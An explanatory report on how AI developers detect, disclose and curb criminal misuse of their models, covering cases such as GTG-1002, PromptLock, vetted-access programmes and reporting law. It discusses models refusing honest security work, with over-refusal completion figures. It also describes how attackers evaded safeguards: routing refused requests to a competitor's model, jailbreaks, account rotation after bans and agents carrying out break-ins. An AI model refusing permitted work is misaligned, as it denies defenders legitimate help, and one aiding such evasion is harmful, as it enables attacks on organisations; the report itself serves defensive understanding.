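Some customers arrange for the provider not to keep the content of their requests, which is called zero data retention. A filter can in principle still score each request as it passes through, but investigators cannot read it later. The virus-research platform used a service with zero data retention to hide its users' requests. Its developers also worked through accounts outside that service, which may be how Anthropic learned so much about them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days, and the researchers kept using Claude through partners with zero data retention.

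Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that classifiers are not enough where the same work can be beneficial or harmful, because they can't reliably identify a user's intent. It wants to keep some records and verify users' identities. The argument applies equally to security testing, though retaining more data exposes honest customers' confidential work to more people and to possible theft.

Users can also split their work between several companies' models. The virus-research platform automatically sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. One company then sees the acceptable parts of a project, and the other sees sensitive requests with little context. The companies can see the whole project only by sharing information, as Anthropic did with the affected developers.

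A provider can often detect misuse earlier than most other investigators. Anthropic may see people planning an influence campaign and writing the material, while social media companies usually see it once its posts are circulating. But Anthropic can't follow the campaign after it goes live, and then has to rely on public reporting and other companies' data. The same is largely true of fraud.

### How did the known cases come to light?

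The following table compares how investigators found the main cases and how long the activity had lasted.

| Case | What brought it to light | How long it had run |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean fake-interview group | Automated account checks | Accounts banned before any prompts |
| GTG-2002, extortion | Anthropic's investigators went looking | Not stated; at least 17 organisations in a month |
| Campaign against Vietnamese organisations | Anthropic's investigators went looking | Nine months |
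| Russian-speaking malware developer (Anthropic, 2025) | Anthropic's Clio tool | Not stated |
| North Korean remote workers | Public reports and shared intelligence | Not stated |
| Seller of AI-written ransomware | Not stated | On criminal forums since at least January 2025; reported that August |
| GTG-1002, espionage | Sustained activity triggered detection | Not stated |
| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Not stated | About three weeks on one stolen key |
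| GTG-50029, hacktivist | Not stated | A month |
| GTG-15001, dating apps | Not stated | At least two weeks |
| Storm-2139, stolen access | Microsoft staff noticed the misuse of a customer's key | Not stated |
| Cambodian scam network (OpenAI, July 2026) | A tip from WhatsApp | Not stated |
| Mexican government breaches | Outside investigators, partly through an attacker's server | Six bodies breached in nine days; wider campaign longer |
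| Amateur who breached at least 14 companies | Session logs on a server the attacker had taken over | Not stated |

The durations are too few and too varied for a meaningful average, and they measure different things. The nine months cover a whole campaign, while the three weeks cover the use of a single key. The two weeks for the dating apps are only the period that Anthropic examined, so the network may have run for much longer.

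In its September 2026 report, Anthropic explains how it found the influence campaigns but not how it found the main hacking cases. It was more open about its methods in 2025, and may now be trying to avoid telling attackers how it detected them.

### How many cases does nobody find?

Developers' own checks miss some serious misuse. The investigations into the North Korean workers and the Cambodian scam network both began with outside information, and there are probably similar schemes that nobody has reported to the developer.

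The missed cases are also unlikely to be a random sample. In the invented example, the ten criminals out of 100 that the filter misses would tend to be those whose activity looks most like normal use. Criminals who use a model for months also give investigators many more chances to notice them than those who ask a few questions and leave. The public cases therefore probably include too many long campaigns and careless attackers, and too few people who used a model briefly for advice or a piece of code.

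Developers and security firms could roughly estimate how much misuse developers miss by checking how many of the attackers found by the firms had already been banned. If security firms found servers belonging to 20 attackers, and the developer had already banned 15 of those attackers, this would suggest that the developer catches about three-quarters of attackers careless enough to expose a server, and perhaps a smaller share of the rest. Developers and security firms do not appear to have published such a comparison, although between them they may already have the records to make one.

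## How is it disclosed, and can outsiders check the reports?

Most of the cases described so far are public because a company chose to write about them, and that company usually holds the records. Unless someone else has evidence from a victim or an attacker's server, readers have to rely on the company's account of what the model did.

### What do the companies publish?

Anthropic publishes its cases in long reports that appear irregularly. The September 2026 report was its fourth since March 2025 and came ten months after the third. A typical entry covers who the attackers seem to be, what they used Claude for and how the company responded. Anthropic identifies most victims only by type of business, such as an airline or an energy company.

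Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes several times a year. According to TechAfrica News (2026), registered users can also get its indicators of compromise. These are traces that help other organisations recognise the same attacker, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files.

OpenAI used to put many cases in one document, but since June 2026 it has mostly published shorter pieces on one or two operations. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) has separate headings for what the group did with AI and what it did without, so readers are less likely to credit the model with the whole operation. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers two more influence campaigns.

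Microsoft also publishes research on attackers, but its most detailed account of stolen AI access is its lawsuit against Storm-2139. The people named in the suit can answer the accusations in court, while someone described in a threat report has no comparable way to contest it.

None of the four routinely publishes attackers' full conversations with a model or says how many cases it left out. They also have products to sell. On November 16, 2026, the day Google reported on automated attacks, it also released *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which describes the threat alongside a defensive product that runs on Gemini.

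### Who finds out privately?

Developers share some information privately before or instead of publishing. Anthropic notified authorities, other companies and some of the organisations affected by the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, but it did not say how many of these organisations it notified.

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company gives indicators to technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it.

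Large companies and security suppliers are well placed to use such indicators. Churches and small clinics are unlikely to have an agreement with Anthropic, though the GTG-2002 extortionist attacked organisations like these. Such organisations would have to hear from Anthropic directly or rely on a supplier that receives the indicators.

### Why did the November 2025 report cause a dispute?

Anthropic claimed in its account of GTG-1002 that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The account contained no indicators of compromise and named no victims. Within days, several security researchers complained that they could not use or check it.

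Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. A researcher who goes by djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, argued that a threat report should help other people find the same attack on their own networks. djnn asked which tools the group had used, what it had stolen and who was at risk.

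Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that without published indicators, other organisations cannot tell whether they were victims too.

Other critics doubted the story itself. Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get models to do things the models refuse to do for everyone else.

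Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open-weight models, so it had an interest in the matter too. Anthropic's report calls for better safeguards and more sharing of threat information, but does not ask for restrictions on open models.

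The accusation of marketing is better supported. Anthropic used the report to argue that Claude's abilities make it "crucial for cyber defense", and a model that can do the work of a hacking team is an impressive product. But Anthropic also disclosed Claude's errors, which it would have left out of a pure advertisement.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward. She still wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up compared with ordinary tools, where the model had gone wrong and how often people had stepped in.

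### How did Anthropic reply?

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic was sharing indicators privately and had not wanted to give them to the general public. This answers part of Beaumont's complaint, but it does not help organisations that were not given the indicators, or researchers who want to test the claims about Claude.

Klein also gave details that the report had left out. He said that building the harness was the hardest part of the operation and that people did it. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, but did not explain how Anthropic arrived at that number.

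Klein also gave more of the reasons for blaming China. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and its targets matched the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared not to work on a Chinese holiday. He said there was further evidence he could not discuss.

### What did the September 2026 report add?

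Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators for most of the hacking cases, such as addresses the attackers had used and websites they controlled. Anthropic also published some of the attackers' online aliases, the names of several malicious programs and a list of the reusable instructions that attackers had written for their agents. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the company also published snippets of malicious code and prompts.

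This answered the most practical of the 2025 complaints. A company can now search its own logs for the published addresses. However, some of the activity dates back to December 2025 and attackers change servers often, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the company was not attacked.

Indicators help much less in judging how much of an attack the model carried out. An outsider would need the session records to check that agents did nearly all of the work in the 34-hour token theft, and Anthropic has not published them.

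Most of the victims are still unnamed, so a reader who suspects that one of the ShinyHunters cases is a breach already in the news has little to confirm it with. Combs reported in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* that one user on X complained that Anthropic was again saying things "that cannot be verified". The complaint is too sweeping for a report with published indicators, but it is fair for the claims about autonomy.

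### Do independent cases support Anthropic's account?

The closest match concerns GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group. It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, redirected some guests' connections and tried to infect their devices. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Microsoft's account is good evidence that the attacks happened, but weaker evidence of Claude's part in them. The two companies may also exchange information privately, so their accounts may not be fully independent.

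Outsiders have also confirmed the identities of people in one of Anthropic's influence cases, a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. The investigation began with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Influence campaigns are easier for outsiders to check because their output is meant to be public.

The best outside evidence on criminal hacking comes from cases that Anthropic did not report first, such as the Mexican government breaches and the amateur's break-ins at at least 14 companies. In both cases, the recovered sessions show agents refusing some requests and carrying out others.

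These cases make Tentler's doubt look weaker. The attackers kept trying, and a partly cooperative model was enough. They do not seem to have had a secret method that worked every time.

Beaumont's point that the techniques were familiar has held up better. Anthropic wrote in September that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique, and that what had changed was the cost of the labour. The two sides disagree less on this than the tone of the 2025 dispute suggests, since Anthropic had already said that GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools.

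None of this confirms the 80 to 90% figure, because nobody outside Anthropic seems to have published evidence from a GTG-1002 victim or from the group's own servers.

### How does a report become a catalogue entry?

MITRE lists GTG-1002 in its ATT&CK catalogue as the "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign". The entry breaks the attack down into standard numbered techniques, such as scanning for weaknesses or using stolen accounts. Defenders can use it to compare the campaign with others and check whether their security products cover the same techniques.

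MITRE's catalogue entry on the campaign makes Anthropic's account easier to use but does not corroborate it, because every technique in the entry is sourced to a single reference, apparently Anthropic's own report.

Secondary accounts can also change details. MITRE's summary describes operations up to and including exfiltration "at approximately 30 entities", but Anthropic had confirmed break-ins at only a handful of them. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. MITRE also says the stolen data left "over Claude", whereas Anthropic described Claude downloading results to a local system and a person approving what to take.

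These errors are small, but people who count AI-assisted attacks often work from catalogues and news stories. Anyone who relied on the wrong sentence would count 30 breaches instead of a handful.

### The ransomware that came from a university

In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET found the program on VirusTotal, a file-scanning site. PromptLock used a language model to write new scripts on the victim's computer, which searched the files, copied some out and encrypted them.

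Researchers at New York University created PromptLock. In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, Md Raz, the study's lead author, explained that they had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing and that ESET found it without knowing where it came from. No criminal had used it against anyone.

ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) said from the start that nobody had seen PromptLock in real attacks and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. But the headline was easier to remember than the caveat, and Raz said the coverage became widespread because PromptLock was presented as malware "in the wild". He did not mind, because people began discussing defences.

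According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned that the ransomware came from NYU two days after announcing its discovery. ESET added a correction on September 3, about a week after the announcement, but kept its claim to have found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. The claim is defensible if "ransomware" means a kind of program, but misleading if readers take it to mean a crime.

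PromptLock ran on gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so it would not have counted as misuse of a commercial model even if a criminal had used it.

Shared catalogues can record corrections as well as errors. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, identifies the university and notes that the program had caused no harm. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so a person should check the original source before relying on the summary.

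The mistake came to light quickly because the program's makers had good reason to come forward. ESET had also published fingerprints for seven samples, so other researchers could examine the same files. A model developer could similarly mistake an authorised security tester for a criminal. If its report left out the tester's name, the target and the conversations, even the tester might not recognise the case.

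### What does the law require?

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires developers to tell the public about crimes that users commit with their models, though both require some reports to authorities.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The definition includes results that the AI led to indirectly, and it makes no exception for crimes by users.

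If a criminal's agent put a hospital out of action and a patient died, the developer would probably have to report it. A large theft of medical records might also qualify, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The fake dating apps are a harder case, since each user may have lost only a little money.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act. The code includes cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, for which developers should submit a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved. This is the clearest rule on criminal hacking, but what counts as serious is open to dispute.

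SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers much less of this. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The category closest to criminal misuse is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack, theft or extortion to count, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight.

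The known criminal cases appear to fall far short of this. If the 17 organisations in GTG-2002 had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the financial threshold. A person was also directing Claude. The state will anonymise its own summaries of the incidents, which are due from 2027.

Other laws require the victim to report. An organisation that loses personal data in the EU normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It may not know whether the thief used a model. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but has no similar general rule for hacking or fraud.

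In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also promised the White House that they would share information about attempts to get around safeguards. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats to their models. These voluntary promises clearly cover some criminal misuse, but they do not oblige anyone to inform the public.

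### Should developers publish more?

Defenders would benefit most from timely, specific information. Easterly argued that they have a harder time learning from an attack and preparing for the next one when reports omit the prompts, code samples and failures. With those details, other developers could search for the same behaviour on their own services, and independent researchers could check whether a model did as much as its maker says.

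The same material could help imitators. A prompt that got past one model's safeguards may work on another, and a well-designed harness can save a criminal weeks of work. The NYU researchers withheld scripts, requests to the model and records of the program's behaviour for this reason, although their project was meant to help defenders. Publishing how a developer caught someone could also show other attackers what to avoid.

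Victims have reasons to want privacy too. Naming a company may expose it to lawsuits, or to further attacks before it has fixed the problem. Naming it also strengthens extortionists who threaten publicity.

Some attackers may even want attention. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could have built its own system. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. This is speculation, and they may simply have chosen the best coding agent available. But if she is right, the news coverage of GTG-1002 gave them some of what they wanted.

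The risks of disclosure apply mainly to prompts, code and detection methods. Much of what the critics asked for would be of little use to a criminal. Anthropic could define its 80 to 90% figure and report how many commands failed and how often a person intervened without publishing any prompts. It could also let outside investigators read the session records under a confidentiality agreement and publish whether they reached the same conclusions.

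## What did developers change, and did it work?

In 2024, developers mostly dealt with misuse by closing accounts afterwards. They now also try to block it as it happens, reserve the models that are best at hacking for vetted customers, and pay for defensive work. They publish few figures on how many attacks these measures prevent, so the best evidence is often how attackers responded.

### Account bans

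A ban stops any agent that depends on the account, but it doesn't undo a theft or stop the person from opening another account. After removing GTG-10007, the espionage group that included two undergraduates, Anthropic therefore added monitoring for people it had banned.

Bans work poorly against groups with many accounts. Staff of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days while copying Claude's reasoning to train their own models. The operator of the virus-research platform and people affiliated with Alibaba also regained access soon after Anthropic banned them.

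These groups had staff and money. A lone extortionist may find a ban harder to get around, although a reseller can supply a new API key. Anthropic does not say how many people in its hacking and fraud cases returned after being banned, and it could count only those it recognised.

### Classifiers adjusted after a case

Developers also use past cases to improve their filters. Anthropic built a classifier after the GTG-2002 extortion campaign in 2025. Guru and colleagues write that their study of banned accounts led the company to update its classifiers and probes so that they look for the techniques of the highest-risk attackers. Anthropic is also working on ways to recognise an agent that carries out many steps of an attack by itself.

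The classifier Anthropic built after GTG-2002 did not end this kind of crime. The following year, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used Claude in much the same way, with less human direction. The classifier may have stopped other people or helped Anthropic find the affiliates, but the company has not said so.

A figure exists for one narrower fix. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. When the models returned on July 1, Fable had a new classifier that blocks this jailbreak "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

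A persistent attacker can try many times, though. If 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic would probably notice so many blocked requests from one account, but might not if the attacker spread them across 50 accounts. The figure also covers only a technique that Anthropic already knew about.

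### Blocking requests as they arrive

By June 2026, Anthropic's most capable models had safeguards that block prohibited requests in real time, such as those to develop ransomware or copy out data in bulk. This is much better than reviewing records later, because some of the break-ins described above took only hours.

OpenAI tightened its filters at about the same time. It reported that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Blocked activity can include harmless requests, so this figure doesn't show how many more criminals were stopped. Suppose an old filter blocked 100 requests, half of them malicious, and a new one blocks 1,000, of which 100 are malicious. The new filter stops only twice as many malicious requests, while the number of harmless requests it blocks rises from 50 to 900. OpenAI acknowledged that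 the measures could create friction for innocent users.

OpenAI had more reason for caution with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It was the first model to reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI switched off the production filters and had other models try to get Astra to give harmful help. In the hardest test, the attacking model could adapt to Astra's answers, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than its predecessors.

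OpenAI had not used these adaptive attackers in training, so the result is some evidence that Astra learned to resist more than familiar tricks. But OpenAI designed and ran the tests, and it keeps part of its evidence on the safeguards in an internal report because the details could help attackers.

### Did Fable's stronger safeguards keep criminals out?

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different limits. Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos blocks less security work and is available only to approved customers. In mid-2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of Mythos's hacking abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. For Fable, Anthropic put strength first. Its generally available models now "block most cyber work", according to the company's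 *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with either model in its September 2026 cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because Anthropic can only report the misuse it finds. The cases also end in August, and Fable 5 had been back on sale only since July 1. Few people had access to Mythos. Attackers could also keep using Opus and Sonnet, which were evidently good enough for the ShinyHunters affiliates.

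Zhipu's experience is better evidence, because its staff tried to use Fable and gave up. They had turned public lists of software flaws into hacking exercises and wanted to train their own model on a leading model's solutions. Fable's safeguards thwarted this, so the staff switched to another American developer's best model for the solutions and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says they chose these two models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

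The case shows that safeguards can make a model not worth attacking, at least for someone who needs many good answers, but a criminal may need only one. Zhipu also still got much of what it wanted from a competitor's model and one of Anthropic's older models.

### Where do blocked attackers go?

If a developer applies strict rules only to its newest models, criminals can switch to its older ones. CrowdStrike's account of the attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation suggests that criminals already look for older models with weak safeguards. The developer could extend the rules to every model it sells, but they would then block the work of many more customers.

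Attackers can also use open-weight models, which no provider can monitor. The South Korean bank attacker relied mainly on a DeepSeek model and sometimes used GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released after its campaign to copy American models' hacking skills. Such copying could plausibly give criminals a protected model's abilities without its safeguards, which Anthropic says do not carry over when another company copies Claude. But nobody has shown that the copying made GLM-5.3 better at hacking or that any improvement helped the attacker.

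Most criminals do not seem to have switched to open-weight models yet. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that these models are approaching the leading commercial ones in hacking ability, but quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, saying that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT. Open-weight models still require a lot of technical expertise and computing power. Criminals can also buy jailbroken versions of leading models on underground markets.

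Safeguards still do some good if they push a criminal towards a model that is harder to run and somewhat less capable, because the attack may take longer, cost more or fail. But the developer can no longer see what the criminal is doing or warn the victim. As open-weight models improve and get easier to run, the benefit will shrink while this disadvantage stays the same.

Attackers don't need a flawless model either. The same Axios article describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which one hacker's AI agents wrote the attack code, stole data and negotiated with the victim, according to the security firm Sysdig. Walton pointed out some odd mistakes, saying the agents may have invented the bitcoin address and seem not to have encrypted the data in a recoverable way. Such mistakes could cost the attacker the ransom, but the victim would still have lost the data. Axios does not say which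 model the hacker used.

### Vetted access for security professionals

Stricter filters also block people who defend systems, so developers now verify customers' identities and loosen the limits for those they approve. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February. In April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and offered them GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them.

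Since August, OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has had two levels. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research. The newest specialist models go to a smaller group first. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported in November that only a small number of approved customers would get GPT-6 Cyber at first, because of fears that it could make attacks much more powerful if misused. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set for a test. OpenAI announced the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, on December 2, with early access for eligible customers but no date for a wider release, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026).

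Google has a similar arrangement for its Flash Cyber model, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. The analysts note that companies with ordinary subscriptions therefore get less capability than the developers know their models have.

Anthropic started with two schemes. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program lifted some of the limits on Opus and Sonnet for vetted professionals. Since October 6, 2026, the second scheme has also included Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels:

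| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, developing attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
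| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Individuals have to prove their identity with an official document, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations have to use a second login step and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, the lowest level will no longer allow long-lived keys. These limits should make stolen keys less useful. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks. Under the seven-day rule, they would have lost access within a week unless they could also steal the replacement key.

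The rules for Red Team Access address the harder problem of whether a test is authorised. Companies' own testing teams have to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic relies on the company's word, so a dishonest employee could get around this rule. Anthropic also generally requires approved customers to let it keep records of their use, and it bans extortion and the mass destruction of data at every level.

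OpenAI also verifies identities and monitors approved users. Since September 1, it has required individual Daybreak members to log in with a physical security key. Astra's system card still lists the takeover of trusted accounts as a risk. Neither company appears to have published how often approved customers misuse their access or lose control of it.

### How often do the safeguards refuse honest work?

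In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The company measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as getting past a login check, that both testers and attackers might make:

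| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Professionals with Daybreak Blue access could get hardly more of this help than anyone else, because Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but the model's own training still leads it to refuse. The older specialist model refused more than two in five requests even from people with the higher level of access, and security researchers complained. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly in response.

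These percentages do not show how often the models refuse honest users in ordinary work, because the test consists of unusually sensitive requests. OpenAI found that Daybreak Blue raised completion to 100% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra for finding, analysing and patching flaws, which is most of what many defenders do. The most useful figure would be the share of blocked requests in real use that came from honest customers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published it.

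Approval times vary a lot. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter for security practitioners, described a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. A team that needs Red Team Access may wait more than two weeks, which is too long if its test is scheduled for the following week.

Small firms and freelancers have the most difficulty qualifying for Anthropic's Red Team Access programme. Individuals cannot apply. A testing firm with neither a recognised accreditation nor public credit for finding a flaw needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work, so a good tester who has just set up alone would probably not qualify. Firms also need separate approval to use the programme for clients. Anthropic warns that even after approval, Claude may refuse work that the rules allow.

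Anthropic replies that everyday secure programming needs no special access, and that it is working to reduce mistaken blocks. OpenAI says it wants more precise safeguards combined with stronger verification. Both answers are reasonable, but for now an honest tester has to hand over identity documents and wait, while a criminal with a stolen key or an open-weight model can start at once.

### Regional limits and resellers

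Anthropic's identity checks cover accounts that appear to be in countries where it does not offer Claude, as well as suspected resellers.

People still get through in large numbers. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. In ten days, it passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax.

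Criminals have fewer resources than these companies, but they can buy from the same kind of reseller. An identity check probably deters casual buyers and makes bulk accounts more expensive. It is less of an obstacle for someone who can steal a verified session, as the GTG-50020 intruder did at other online services. Anthropic publishes no figures on how many people fail its checks or how many of those return.

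### Help for defenders

Developers also try to make attacks harder, whichever model the attacker uses, by helping defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and in December OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business also offered critical services up to $25 million in cloud credits. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. In October, Anthropic began offering free security scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help protect systems such as power grids and water supplies.

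Credits pay for the use of models, so they cost the developers less than their face value and may bring in customers. They can still fund useful work. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, and Google has issued a fix. OpenAI also used the model to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. In August, it was still working with others to repair them.

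After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm it, repair it and get users to install the update. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that Project Glasswing's partners had uncovered many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A published fix can help attackers until users install it, because a system like exploit_agent can work out an attack from it.

Better software also does little against the stolen or weak passwords that the ShinyHunters affiliates and the firewall attacker relied on. For many of their victims, a second login step might have helped more than a model that finds unknown flaws.

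### Arrests, prosecutions and lawsuits

Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139, the network that sold stolen access to models, is the clearest example of a provider suing people over the misuse of its models. Microsoft lists no arrests or convictions in the case.

Developers' threat reports usually end with the ban. Anthropic says it engaged government authorities over the ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, but not whether anyone was charged. This does not show that prosecutions are rare, because criminal cases can take years and prosecutors can charge someone with breaking into a computer without mentioning the model they used. Anthropic also seldom names suspects or victims, so an outsider would find it hard to match a later arrest to a GTG number.

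Banning an account is easier than prosecuting its owner. A developer can close an account for breaking its terms without knowing who owns it, but police have to identify and reach a suspect. The four people Microsoft named appeared to live in four different jurisdictions. Session logs can help identify a suspect, as they did with the amateur in Addis Ababa, but an arrest depends on the authorities where the suspect lives.
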